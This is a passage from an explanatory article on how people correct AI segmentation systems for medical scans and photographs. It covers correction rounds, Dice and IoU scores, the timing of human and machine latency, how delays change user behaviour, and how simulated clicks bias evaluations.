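# Human correction of AI perception systems: when another round of feedback is worth the delay

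## What it means to correct a perception system

A perception system is an AI system that turns sensor data, such as photographs, medical scans or video, into labels, boxes, outlines or locations. Hospitals use these systems to outline tumours, and robots use them to find a way around obstacles. Their output is often good but sometimes wrong, so many of them let a person point out a mistake, and the system then produces a new output. Engineers call this having a human in the loop, meaning that the person helps produce the output rather than only reviewing it afterwards. A correction usually improves the output, but it takes time, and usually somebody or something is waiting for the result.

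### One tumour, one click

A CT scan is a three-dimensional image made of voxels, small blocks that correspond to the pixels of a photograph. To measure the volume of a liver tumour, a doctor needs to know which voxels belong to it. The set of those voxels (or pixels, in a photograph) is the segmentation mask. Making the mask by hand means tracing the tumour's border slice by slice, which can take from a few minutes to 150 minutes for a single lesion, according to Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists.

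With an interactive model, the doctor clicks on the tumour instead, and the model returns a three-dimensional mask of it. She scrolls through the slices, sees that the mask stops short at one edge and clicks on the missed part. The model draws a new mask, and she finds nothing worth changing and accepts it. Each click is an interaction, which means one piece of input from the person. In other tools, an interaction may be a box, a brush stroke or a sentence. A positive click marks tissue that the mask missed, and a negative click marks healthy tissue that it wrongly covers.

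A correction round is one cycle in which the user inspects the output, gives one or more interactions and receives a new output. The software doesn't have to set the number of rounds. In *MEOW* (2026), a research system for medical scans, the user may stop once they judge the mask good enough.

*nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for 3D scans that redraws the mask roughly as follows. The network receives the image, the doctor's interactions and its own previous mask. The interactions enter as extra image layers, with separate layers for positive and negative input. Each new interaction cuts the strength of the older ones by a tenth, so the latest stands out. The network then predicts the whole mask again. A click on the left edge can therefore change the right edge too, for better or worse, so a careful doctor has to check more than the spot she clicked.

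Some corrections clarify what the user wants rather than repair an error. A click inside a liver tumour could mean the tumour alone or the whole liver including the tumour, and only further input can show which one the doctor wants. Isensee and colleagues trained their network on varied labels for the same anatomy so that it could follow the user's intention in such cases.

The length of a round is the sum of machine latency and human time. Machine latency is the time from the person's input to the updated output, including computation and network delay. Human time is the time the person spends inspecting, deciding and acting. On a high-end consumer graphics card, nnInteractive computes the mask of a small structure such as a tumour in 120 to 200 milliseconds. A whole liver takes about 1.2 seconds, and rare high-resolution cases take 3.7 seconds. These figures cover only computation, so a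 hospital that runs the model on a distant server would have to add network delay. The doctors who tried the system needed about three minutes per case, most of which was presumably human time.

### IoU and Dice

Judging whether a round improved the mask requires a score. The two common scores compare the predicted mask, A, with a reference mask, B, usually an expert's outline. Both range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The notation |A| means the number of voxels in A.

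IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of voxels the two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them contains. Dice is twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes. For example, a very small tumour might have 100 voxels. The model's first mask has 80 voxels, 70 in the tumour and 10 in healthy tissue. After the doctor's click, the mask gains 20 of the 30 tumour voxels it had missed but keeps the 10 healthy ones.

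| | First mask | After one click |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels in the mask | 80 | 100 |
| Voxels shared with the reference | 70 | 90 |
| Voxels in either mask | 110 | 110 |
| IoU | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Dice | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The same click raises one score by 0.18 and the other by 0.12, so readers comparing gains per round across papers have to check which score each paper used. The formula Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) is exact for a single mask but only approximate for averages over many masks. *Deep learning with interactive segmentation for risk stratification of cystic renal lesions*, a study of kidney scans, reports a mean Dice of 88.5% and a mean IoU of 80.5% for one model on one set of patients, while the formula converts that IoU to a Dice of 89.2%.

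A bigger difficulty is that a person drew the reference too. In *Interactive Segmentation and Annotation of Medical Images*, Marinov (2026) collects figures on how well human annotators agree, including an IoU of about 54% for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, 81% for the pancreas in CT and 90% for the stomach. Liver tumours seem to be among the easier targets. In *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)*, a collection of liver scans, the Dice score between two radiologists was 0.94 at one centre and 0.92 at the other. But there a junior radiologist corrected AI-generated masks and a senior one reviewed the result, so the two may have agreed more than if they had drawn independently.

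Once a mask agrees with the reference about as well as a second expert would, another round of correction may only move the outline towards one expert's habits. Further correction also cannot remove errors that come from the scan itself. For example, Chupetlovska and colleagues show a small liver metastasis that measures 0.97 cubic centimetres in 5-millimetre slices and 0.85 cubic centimetres in 1-millimetre slices.

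### What waits on the answer

The doctor with the liver scan is finishing a single result that someone will use. People also correct perception systems to make training labels, or to help a machine get past a difficulty while it is operating, and delay has different consequences in each case.

A model learns from examples with known answers, called training labels, and people have to supply or check many of them. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built a high-quality set with 52 million masks. A model proposes masks for a phrase such as "striped cat". Verifiers, at first people and later mostly other AI models, accept or reject each mask and check whether every striped cat in the picture has one. Pictures that fail the completeness check go to people, who add, remove or edit masks. Delays hold up the dataset and eventually a training run, but no single picture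 is urgent. An extra minute per picture costs roughly a minute's wages, which over millions of pictures adds up to the whole budget.

When a correction is meant to finish a single result, a particular person is waiting for that result. Radiotherapy for lung cancer, for example, requires an outline of the tumour on the planning scan. *LeCor* (2026) describes the usual workflow, in which a model proposes a contour and a clinician refines it. The patient's treatment cannot be planned until the contour is finished. An hour's delay may not harm the patient, but ten extra minutes of the clinician's time are taken from someone else's appointment. Any error left in the contour carries over into the treatment plan and can put the radiation in the wrong place.

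A delivery robot might stop on a pavement because its perception system can't tell whether a dark patch ahead is a puddle or a hole. The robot stands idle, and perhaps blocks the way, until a remote operator looks at the camera image and marks the patch as safe. Unlike a CT scan, the scene keeps changing while the operator thinks, so a correction that was right when the operator made it can be wrong by the time it arrives.

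Corrections also differ in whether the person waits for the result. In synchronous correction the person waits for each update, as the doctor does between her click and the new mask. Marinov lists low latency among the requirements for clinical use in this setting. In asynchronous correction the person submits the input, does other work and returns later. Machine latency then takes up little of the person's time, but the result still arrives late and the person has to remember where they left off. One project can use both. In Meta's labelling operation, failed pictures move to a separate correction stage, which nobody has to attend to at once. Within that stage, an annotator edits masks in a browser with an earlier interactive model and waits for each redraw. For the stopped robot, asynchronous correction helps only the operator, because the robot still has to wait.

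### Correcting an output and retraining the model

The model did not change when the doctor accepted her mask, so it would make the same mistake on an identical scan tomorrow. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of the field, Sporring (2026) stresses the difference between refining the current mask and training a model to do better on later images. In a system like Meta's Segment Anything, someone can keep improving a mask by adding clicks without changing the model's parameters, the numbers set by training.

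Some systems take a middle approach. *LeCor* adds a small group of parameters that change during a session, so that a click on one slice improves the outline of the whole lesion, and resets them at the start of every case. *BrainIAC* (2026), a system for brain lesions, keeps its changes, so each patient's scan is processed by a slightly different model. When the user has finished, it treats the final mask as the correct answer and takes one training step towards producing that mask without clicks. It then generates new clicks wherever its unaided prediction is still wrong and trains on responding to them. This relies on the final mask being good. If a tired doctor accepts a poor one, her error affects the model used for later patients.

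If corrections feed back into the model, a round can be worth more than the improvement on the current image. Sporring reports one test of Cellpose 2.0, a tool for outlining cells, in which an annotator corrected masks while the model retrained before each new image. The annotator drew 167 objects by hand, compared with 663 when correction and training were separate. The test involved only one annotator, and some of the difference came from the retrained model's earlier training on other data. Better masks don't prove that the model will do better on later images, so a developer who promises both needs separate evidence for each.

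### From photo cut-outs to prompts

Interactive segmentation began largely as a way to cut objects out of photographs. In a method that Yuri Boykov and Marie-Pierre Jolly published in 2001, the user marks a few pixels as object and a few as background, and an algorithm finds the best boundary consistent with those marks. GrabCut, from 2004, needs little more than a box around the object. Correction by retraining dates from the same period. In Crayons, from 2003, users trained a classifier by painting examples, looking at the result and painting over the errors.

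Deep learning made each click more effective. Sun, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *CFR-ICL*, trace the progression from DIOS, an early neural network that took clicks as extra input layers, through RITM, which also took the previous mask as input, to SimpleClick. On a standard set of 50 photographs, DIOS needed an average of 6.0 clicks to pass an IoU of 0.90, and the large version of SimpleClick needed 1.4. The clicks came from a simulated user, a program that compares the mask with the known answer and clicks on an error. The averages therefore show how many clicks a user would need if they never tired and already knew the right outline.

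Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) of 2023 turned the approach into a general tool that responds to prompts such as points and boxes on almost any picture. SAM 2 extended it to video, with a memory that carries the mask from frame to frame, as *Retrieval-Augmented Visual Prompting* (2026) recounts. SAM 3, from November 2025, added words. It accepts:

- a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", for which it finds every matching object
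- example boxes, each with a positive or negative label, which show it what to include or leave out
- points, boxes and masks that pick out one particular object

These prompts correct different errors. If SAM 3 misses one bus in a car park, the user draws a positive box around it. If it finds the bus but the mask spills onto the road, the user fixes that one mask with positive and negative clicks. Long descriptions work only if a language model first turns them into simple phrases.

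Meta has already replaced SAM 3 with a modest update, *SAM 3.1*, released on 27 March 2026. It is a drop-in substitute that tracks up to 16 objects in one pass and raises video speed from 16 to 32 frames per second when there are a moderate number of objects. Its model card lists the same kinds of prompt: text, points, boxes and masks. No SAM 4 appears to exist as of December 2026. A specialist model is still the more natural choice for the liver tumour, since Meta concedes that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised medical and scientific concepts without further training on them.

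### The price of one more round

Models now produce mostly correct results with very little help, but the remaining errors take the most work to correct. Sun and colleagues tested a smaller version of SimpleClick on a harder set of images taken from video. It needed an average of 5.5 simulated clicks to pass an IoU of 0.90 and 12.2 to pass 0.95, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 took more clicks than reaching 0.90.

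The doctor accepted the mask at a Dice score of 0.90. Another click might have raised the score to 0.93, done nothing, or damaged a part that was already right. She couldn't have known which in advance, but she could have roughly estimated how many seconds or minutes of her own time it would take, how long the machine would take to respond, and how the wait would affect the patient. The benefit of another click and the effects of waiting are different for a labeller or a robot operator, but each of them also has to judge whether the expected gain from one more round outweighs the harm of the delay.

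## Where the time in one round goes

When a doctor clicks on the edge of a liver tumour that the AI missed, the new mask appears in a fraction of a second. She spends far longer looking at the scan before she clicks, and she looks again after the mask changes. Shortening a round requires knowing how much of the time the person and the machine each take, and whether a slower machine also makes the person slower.

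### The parts of a round

A round has six parts. The doctor inspects the mask by scrolling through the slices. She decides whether it needs a change and where to click. She moves the pointer and clicks. Her input travels to the computer that runs the model, and the new mask travels back (transmission). In between, the model computes the mask (computation). Then she checks the new mask.

It is easy to count the check twice, because looking over a new mask is also the inspection that begins the next round. Three rounds involve four looks at a mask, not six. For a case with k rounds, the total time is

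T = (I₁ + D₁ + A₁ + N₁ + C₁) + ... + (Iₖ + Dₖ + Aₖ + Nₖ + Cₖ) + F

Here I, D and A are the times for inspecting, deciding and acting, N is transmission time, C is computation time, and F is the time for the final check, after which the doctor accepts the mask.

*How Participants Respond to Computer Delays* (Scholz, Graefe and Prinz, 2024) splits an exchange between a person and a computer at similar points. Something appears on the screen, the person decides what to do and completes the action, the computer detects the action, and the result appears. Software can record a time for all of these except the decision, because nothing happens on the screen when the person decides. A practical log therefore treats inspecting and deciding as one interval.

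| Part | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and deciding | the mask appears on the screen | the user makes the first click |
| Acting | the user makes the first click | the user finishes the last click or stroke |
| Whole wait | the user finishes the last click or stroke | the new mask appears on the screen |
| Computation | the model receives the input | the model finishes the mask |
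| Transmission | (whole wait minus computation) | |
| Final check | the last mask appears on the screen | the user accepts it |

The network delay can be estimated by timing the whole wait on the hospital workstation, timing the computation on the distant server, and subtracting the second from the first. The result also includes any time the request spent in a queue and the time the screen took to redraw. This method avoids the common error of subtracting a timestamp on one machine from a timestamp on the other. The two clocks can disagree by more than the network delay, so that difference may be meaningless.

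The log also has to record the delay users actually experienced, which may differ from the intended one. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, set a chatbot to begin its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. They had to exclude 63 of 309 participants because their typical wait was more than a fifth longer than planned. The log's timestamps must also be precise enough to capture short delays. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used a large collection of ChatGPT conversations with times logged in whole seconds, and about 9% of the replies have a recorded latency of zero. In such a log, nnInteractive's response time to a click on a small tumour would usually be recorded as zero.

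A user may pause for a long time before a click because the case is hard or because they were interrupted. In one analysis, Scholz and colleagues dropped the 7% of responses that were faster than about 0.3 seconds or slower than about 2.5 seconds, as possible slips and distractions. That is reasonable when every question is about equally hard, but in a correction tool the same filter would throw out the difficult masks. It would be better to log when the user leaves the window and keep the other long gaps.

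### The slowest cases

Suppose a server returns 90 out of 100 masks in 0.2 seconds and the other ten in 5 seconds. The mean is 0.68 seconds, which matches neither actual wait. If the slow responses fall at random, a doctor who needs five rounds for a case has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one, even though only 10% of responses are slow. That chance grows with the number of rounds.

However, slow responses often aren't random. nnInteractive takes longest on large structures in high-resolution scans, so a clinic that mostly outlines whole livers will wait longer than one that outlines small tumours. An average over both clinics would understate the wait at the first and overstate it at the second.

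The best recent evidence on how much the slowest cases matter comes from chatbots. Chen and colleagues studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and compare the answers. They measured how long the answers took relative to the norm for the same model and length of text, and whether the visitor asked a second question, as 23% did. The share who continued hardly changed across the fastest 80% of conversations, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. It was 0.9 percentage points lower in the next 10% and 3.6 points lower in the slowest 10%, where the median wait was 111 seconds.

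On average, doubling the wait led to a loss of 1.3 points. A manager who saw only that figure might pay to speed up every answer a little, though nearly all the loss was in the slowest fifth. The comparison between tenths is a correlation, and people with certain kinds of question might both wait longer and leave sooner. But Chen and colleagues found a similar average effect when they used only the slowdowns caused by busy providers, which had little to do with the individual visitor.

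A correction tool should therefore report the mean, median and 95th percentile separately for human time and machine latency, along with the slowest single case. It should also count the cases that users abandon. These have no finishing time, so the average excludes them, and a tool can look faster because its most frustrated users have left.

### 2.5 million objects, four clicks at a time

The largest published study to time human corrections is now seven years old. In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators*, Benenson, Popov and Ferrari (2019) had 100 full-time annotators at Google correct masks for 2.5 million objects, in 300 categories, from the public photograph collection OpenImages. Most earlier work had used simulated users or no more than about 50 objects.

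Each object already had a box around it. One model turned the box into a first mask, and an annotator placed up to four clicks on the parts that were wrong. A second model then drew a new mask from the image, the box and the clicks. There were three rounds of correction, several days apart. If an annotator thought the mask was good enough, they gave no clicks and the object left the process. A panel beside the image showed the rules for the category, such as whether a belt is part of a pair of trousers. The rules mattered because, when Benenson and colleagues gave 30 novices no detailed policies, the novices split almost evenly on questions such as whether a bottle's handle belongs to the bottle.

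Annotators took about 4 seconds to decide that a mask was good enough. When they found something to correct, they made the first click after about 8 seconds, and each further click took about 3 seconds. So they spent most of the time before the first click looking and deciding. They clicked faster on large errors than on small ones.

By these figures, a round with four clicks should take 17 seconds, but the average round took only 11.4 seconds, even though 70% of rounds had four clicks. Rounds with four clicks were also faster than rounds with three. Benenson and colleagues suggest that annotators quickly use all four clicks on masks with large, obvious errors, while those who stop at three have spent time deciding not to make a fourth. The time per click depends on how hard the error is to find, so multiplying the number of clicks by a fixed number of seconds can give a badly wrong estimate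 of a round's length.

The rounds took 10.8, 11.7 and 11.9 seconds on average. Benenson and colleagues attribute the increase to errors becoming smaller and harder to find. The days between rounds may also have contributed, since annotators returning to an object have to look at it afresh, but the published averages can't be used to separate the two causes. Times also varied widely by category, with the fastest tenth of categories averaging less than 8.7 seconds per round and the slowest tenth more than 12.7.

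To measure quality, the team also corrected masks for photographs in COCO, another public collection. People had drawn COCO's original masks as polygons, corner by corner. Annotators from the same pool of 100 painted very careful masks of some objects by hand as the reference.

| Method | Human time per object | Mean IoU with the reference | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of clicks | 34 s | 84% | 75% |
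| Hand-drawn polygons | 108 s (estimate) | 82% | 65% |
| Careful painting | about 137 s | 90% (two painters compared) | 79% |

Clicking was about three times as fast as drawing polygons. Making 2.5 million masks takes roughly 24,000 hours by clicking, at 34 seconds each, and 75,000 hours by drawing polygons, at 108 seconds each. Benenson and colleagues did not measure the 108 seconds but estimated it from an older report of drawing speed, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of corners. Clicking would still be faster if that estimate were somewhat too high. The 34 seconds also exclude the time spent drawing the original box.

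The gain in quality is less certain because the same pool of annotators made the painted reference and the clicked masks under the same rules, while the COCO polygons came from an earlier project. Some of the two-point difference in IoU may therefore come from disagreement about what counts as part of an object. The segmentation models the team trained on each set of masks scored nearly the same, 53% for the clicked masks and 52% for the polygons.

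Annotators accepted a mask without any clicks in only 2.1% of cases. Benenson and colleagues concluded that the annotators used this option too rarely and corrected tiny details instead. The annotators were full-time staff with a bias towards quality, and clicking on a slight error is easier than judging that a mask is good enough. Some of the 34 seconds probably improved accuracy very little.

### Human time against machine latency

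The 34 seconds include no waiting for the machine, because the models redrew the masks in the days between rounds. If the annotator had stayed at the screen and waited for each update, the human share of the round would be H / (H + L), where H is human time and L is machine latency. The table below gives this share for an average round in the campaign and for a single follow-up click, which takes 0.9 seconds.

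| Machine latency | Human share, 11.4 s of human time | Human share, 0.9 s of human time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 98% | 82% |
| 1 s | 92% | 47% |
| 3.7 s | 75% | 20% |
| 10 s | 53% | 8% |

The first three latencies roughly match nnInteractive's times for a small tumour, a whole liver and the rare slow scan. Once the machine answers in under a second, the person takes nearly all the time in an ordinary round. Halving a latency of 0.2 seconds would save less than 1% of the round. Helping the annotator find the error in a quarter less time would save around 2 seconds, if looking and deciding take up most of the 8 seconds before the first click.

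The right-hand column is the exception. A user who clicks quickly and gets a new mask after each click does notice a one-second latency, which is then more than half of the time per click. The 0.9 seconds comes from *Rethinking Interactive Image Segmentation* (Bragantini, Falcão and Najman, 2021), which uses an estimate from earlier research of 2.4 seconds for the first click and 0.9 seconds for each further one.

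The estimate of click time can change which method looks faster. Bragantini and colleagues proposed labelling similar objects in many pictures at once, and they timed a volunteer at 5.96 seconds per picture on one set of photographs. For a rival method that used three clicks, they calculated 4.2 seconds from the fixed click times, at about the same accuracy. With the times that Benenson and colleagues measured, three clicks would take about 14 seconds, making the rival much slower.

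Neither set of numbers fits every case. Benenson's annotators had rules to consult and errors to search for, while someone cutting one obvious object out of a photograph may well click within 2.4 seconds. The models have also improved since 2019, so they leave fewer large errors to click on. People still see and move no faster than they did then, so if the remaining errors are small, each click may now take longer.

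### People slow down when the machine does

The calculation above treats human time as fixed, whatever the machine does. Olguín Muñoz, Klatzky and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Impact of delayed response on Wearable Cognitive Assistance*. A wearable cognitive assistant uses a camera to track what a person is doing and gives the next instruction when they finish a step. In the experiment, 40 students sat at a table with a camera and a screen and added or removed LEGO bricks as the assistant instructed.

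The researchers secretly delayed the assistant's responses by 0, 0.6, 1.125, 1.65, 2.175, 2.7 or 3.0 seconds. Each delay applied for a block of 4, 8 or 12 steps, and every student went through all 21 combinations of delay and block length in a varying order. The researchers measured execution time, from when an instruction appeared to when the student finished the step. This excludes the added delay, so a student who worked at a constant pace would have the same execution time at every delay.

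Execution time rose with the delay. Students were on average 12% slower at a delay of 1.65 seconds and 26% slower at 3.0 seconds than with no delay. Delays had more effect in longer blocks. Partial eta squared, the proportion of variation a factor explains after setting aside the variation that other factors explain, was 0.28 for delay, 0.20 for block length and 0.09 for the two in combination.

This was partly because students sped up less when there was a delay. Without a delay, they did the last four steps of a 12-step block 36% faster than the first four. With a 3.0-second delay, this improvement almost disappeared.

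The slowing also outlasted the delay. The team compared the first four steps of a block after a long delay (2.175 seconds or more) with the same steps after a short one. Students were slower after the long delay in three of the four comparisons, including the one where the new block had no delay. How long this lasts beyond four steps is unknown. Users may therefore keep working more slowly for some time after a slow server recovers.

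Stress doesn't seem to explain the effect of delay. Heart rate and skin conductance, a common sign of arousal, showed no trend with delay, and every student completed every step correctly. Olguín Muñoz and colleagues think that quick responses let people carry out a sequence almost automatically, while delays make them attend to each step again. That fits the data, but they didn't test it directly. People who scored higher on neuroticism, a personality trait, tended to take longer at the longest delay (a correlation of 0.40), so users differed in ways the average doesn't show.

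If the same percentages held for an 11.4-second correction round, a 3.0-second delay would add another 3.0 seconds of human time, for a total of 6.0 seconds. They may well not hold, because outlining a tumour takes more judgement than placing a brick, and another experiment with a similar delay found no such slowing.

In that experiment, Scholz and colleagues had people decide which of two four-digit numbers was larger, 300 times over. One group had no added delay, and the other three had delays averaging 1.65 seconds that were constant, somewhat variable or very variable. Among the 100 people who finished, more variable delays did not make people slower or more annoyed, and delays did not produce more errors, so the researchers confirmed none of their three main hypotheses. In a further analysis that allowed for age, the people with delays spent almost a minute less in total on their answers.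 They may have used the wait to clear the previous numbers from their minds.

The study had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate effect, so it can't rule one out. Participants also dropped out more often in the three groups with delays (33 people, about 32% of those who started) than in the group without delays (3 people, about 9%). Scholz and colleagues had no evidence that frustration was the reason. But if the people who coped worst with delays did leave, the remaining participants would look more tolerant than users in general.

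### Waiting changes what people do

A delay can also change which actions people choose. In a 2014 experiment described in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer asked 16 people to explore two large datasets through linked charts and say aloud what they noticed. For one dataset, the software added 500 milliseconds to each operation. Brushing (moving the mouse over a bar to highlight the matching data in other charts) slowed from 20 to 520 milliseconds, and zooming slowed from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds.

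With the delay, people moved the mouse less, brushed less and saw less of the data. They also made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute. Brushing fell partly because the software skipped actions that arrived too fast for it to process, but people also attempted fewer of them. Those who had the delay in their first session still made observations at a lower rate in their second, without the delay. Six of the 16 participants noticed no difference in speed, and 15 thought the delay had no effect on what they did. Asking users whether a tool is fast enough is therefore a poor substitute for timing them.

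Fewer actions don't always mean worse work. Liu and Heer describe earlier experiments by O'Hara and Payne, in which people planned more when each move in a puzzle took more time or effort, and solved it in fewer moves. A doctor with a slow model might choose her clicks more carefully, or place several before asking for a new mask. But she might also accept a poor outline to avoid another wait. Both would result in fewer logged rounds, so the log also has to include the quality of the accepted mask.

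People seem to avoid waiting only when they know enough to choose. Battle, Crouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*, hid two pictures of a dinosaur among 400 tiles, most of which showed birds. Tiles on the way to one dinosaur loaded at once, while tiles on the way to the other took up to 14 seconds. When people had no idea where to look, or knew only which half to search, the delay did not affect which dinosaur they found first. When they knew a dinosaur was either directly left or directly right, 19 out of 20 people in the 14-second group found the fast one first, compared with 10 out of 21 when neither was slow. Similarly, someone using a correction tool who knows two ways to fix a mask might pick the quicker one even if it is less accurate.

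Chatbot studies from 2025 and 2026 found mixed effects of delay. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the fastest system they had tried, and they rejected the slowest. Tan and colleagues gave 240 people writing and advice tasks, with a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. The three groups sent about the same number of prompts, but the 2-second group rated the answers slightly less thoughtful, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 6.1 in the other two. Some participants took the wait as a sign that the machine was thinking.

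Chen and colleagues found that the same stored answers won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched them being written and 29% when they appeared all at once. Among answers that visitors watched being written, taking longer brought no detectable advantage. People's opinion of an output is evidently a poor guide to its quality when the timing differs, which is another reason to score masks against a reference.

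The chatbot results conflict less than they appear to. Tan's participants had agreed to complete three tasks for pay, so they had a reason to keep going. Visitors to compar:IA were free to leave, and more of them left after the longest waits. Correction tools have both kinds of user. A paid labeller will probably wait for a slow redraw, while a busy doctor may go back to drawing by hand.

### Do fixed thresholds hold up?

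Designers often quote three limits for response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within 1 second preserves the flow of thought, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. The idea goes back to Robert Miller's 1968 analysis. Ben Shneiderman and Catherine Plaisant's textbook, as Battle and colleagues summarise it, instead varies the limit by task: 50 to 150 milliseconds for typing and pointing, 1 second for simple frequent tasks, 2 to 4 seconds for common ones and 8 to 12 seconds for complex ones. It doesn't define what makes a task simple, common or complex.

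The 0.1-second limit is plausible for continuous movement. In Liu and Heer's study, brushing got worse when its latency rose from 20 to 520 milliseconds, and adding 1 second of delay had made the software unusable for participants in an early trial. The study compared only 20 and 520 milliseconds, so the harm could begin anywhere between them. When someone paints a correction with a brush, the safe design is to draw the stroke under the pointer immediately and update the mask afterward.

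One second is a poor dividing line. Liu and Heer's users became less active when the delay was about half a second, while Battle and colleagues saw no effect from a half-second delay in their pilot studies. When Battle's team repeated the left-or-right search with delays spread evenly from 0 to 14 seconds, the preference for the fast dinosaur appeared to grow gradually with the delay, though the trend was statistically weak. They found no point where behaviour changed suddenly.

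The evidence for a ten-second limit is no stronger. People in Tan's experiment behaved much the same with waits of 9 and 20 seconds, and compar:IA's visitors tolerated median waits of up to 40 seconds with little loss. But those visitors had text to read while they waited. A doctor waiting for a new mask has only the old one to look at, so may well lose patience sooner.

Even limits set for one particular task can mislead. Earlier research on the LEGO assistant had concluded that users notice a delay from 0.6 seconds and find the assistant basically unusable beyond 2.7 seconds. Yet all 40 students finished every step without error, including those at 3.0 seconds, and students were already 12% slower at 1.65 seconds, well within the usable range. The students were earning course credit, which may have made them more patient than ordinary users.

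It is still reasonable to start with the old limits of about 0.1 seconds for anything that follows the pointer and about 1 second for a new mask after a click. But a hospital can't use them to work out how much a model that takes 2 seconds to respond hinders its doctors. To measure that, the hospital could add a second or two to the response time for some randomly chosen cases, then compare the total time, the accuracy of the accepted masks and the number of cases that doctors abandon with those for the other cases.

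## How to measure what each round adds to accuracy

A hospital that times its correction rounds knows what they cost. To find out what they gain, it also has to score the mask after every round, including the ones before the last. A plot of the score against the number of rounds usually rises steeply at first and then flattens. The gain from round k is

gₖ = aₖ − aₖ₋₁

where aₖ is the accuracy after round k, such as the Dice score, and a₀ is the accuracy before any correction. Dividing the gain by 1 − aₖ₋₁ gives the share of the remaining shortfall that the round removed. The doctor's click on the liver tumour, which raised Dice from 0.78 to 0.90, removed about 55% of it.

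A large gain may only mean that the model started badly. Hadlich, Marinov and colleagues (2023), in *Sliding Window FastEdit*, trained a model to outline tumours in whole-body PET scans, which show where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. One version, trained only with clicks, had a Dice score of 24% before any correction and 86% after ten rounds of simulated clicks. Another version, which first learned to work without clicks, rose from 68% to 85%. The clicks added 61 points to the first version and 17 to the second, yet the two ended up almost equal. Gain per round is therefore hard to interpret without the starting and final scores.

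### Summaries of the curve

The most common measure is the average number of clicks per object needed to reach a target accuracy. Tests often set the target at an IoU of 0.90 and stop after 20 clicks. An object that never reaches the target counts as 20 clicks, the same as one that reaches it on the twentieth. *TETRIS* (Moskalenko, Shakhuro and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a major drawback. If nine objects need 2 clicks each and the tenth never reaches the target, the average is 3.8 clicks, which looks good despite the failure. The share of objects that miss the target has to appear next to the average.

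Accuracy after a fixed budget, such as Dice after ten rounds, doesn't hide failures in this way. But it gives the same score to a system that reaches 0.85 on the first click and one that reaches it on the tenth.

The area under the curve rewards early gains. In its simplest form, it is the average accuracy over the first N rounds:

AUC = (a₁ + a₂ + ... + a_N) / N

Esmaeili, Borges and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for clinically driven interactive segmentation evaluation*, point out that this can penalise a system that needs more interactions but produces a better final mask. They ran 100 rounds of simulated corrections with four models on five kinds of medical scan. On brain tumours, SegVol, which processes the scan in three dimensions, was ahead for the first 60 rounds. SAM-Med2D, which works slice by slice, then overtook it and produced the best final mask. A tester who stopped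 at 20 rounds would choose a different model from one who stopped at 100. Few doctors would click through 60 rounds on one tumour, so SegVol's early lead probably matters more in practice.

The target also needs a reason. Esmaeili and colleagues trained nnU-Net, a widely used automatic method, on each task and used its lower-quartile Dice score as the target, the level that about three-quarters of its masks reach. An interactive system that can't reach that level is hard to justify for a task a hospital repeats often, because the automatic method takes up no one's time.

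None of these summaries includes time, and plotting accuracy against seconds instead of clicks can reverse a ranking. In the made-up example below, a person takes 3 seconds over each click. System A then takes 5 seconds to redraw the mask and System B takes 1 second, so a round lasts 8 seconds with A and 4 seconds with B.

| Measured after | IoU of System A | IoU of System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 click | 0.78 | 0.70 |
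| 2 clicks | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 3 clicks | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 8 seconds | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 16 seconds | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 24 seconds | 0.90 | 0.92 |

System A is more accurate after any given number of clicks, but System B is more accurate at each of the times shown because it allows twice as many clicks in the same time. The interactive track of the DAVIS challenge, a competition in outlining objects in video, scored accuracy against time. Results measured this way depend on the computer and on how fast the person works, so a good report plots accuracy against both clicks and time.

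### How a simulated user places clicks

Each correction depends on the mask before it, so clicks that people made on one model's mistakes are useless for testing another model. Collecting new ones for every model and every round would be very expensive. Researchers therefore usually let a program do the clicking. Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024), in *RClicks*, describe the standard procedure, which works like this:

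1. The program compares the mask with the reference and marks every pixel that the mask missed or wrongly covered.
2. It picks the largest connected area of error.
3. It places a positive or negative click, whichever the error calls for, on the point in that area furthest from the edge.
4. The model draws a new mask, and the program starts again until the mask reaches the target or the clicks run out.

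For several reasons, this makes the system look better than it is. The program has the reference, so it never clicks on a part that was already right, and its clicks always match the reference on where a tumour ends. It always finds the largest error, even if a person would barely see it. It also clicks in the middle of the error, which is a favourable place, and a model can adapt too closely to clicks there.

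Moskalenko and colleagues measured how favourable the standard simulated user is. Starting near the middle of the object, they used an optimisation method to move each click towards the position that would produce the worst mask, then did the same for the best mask. They tested RITM, the click-based model that preceded SimpleClick, on DAVIS images and averaged its IoU over ten clicks. The standard simulated user achieved 86.7%, compared with 88.5% for the best clicks and 78.7% for the worst. For Meta's SAM, the figures were 87.5%, 88.6% and 83.4%. The standard user therefore scored near the top of the range for both models, though the low figures don't predict real performance, because real users don't search for the worst place to click.

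### Where real people click

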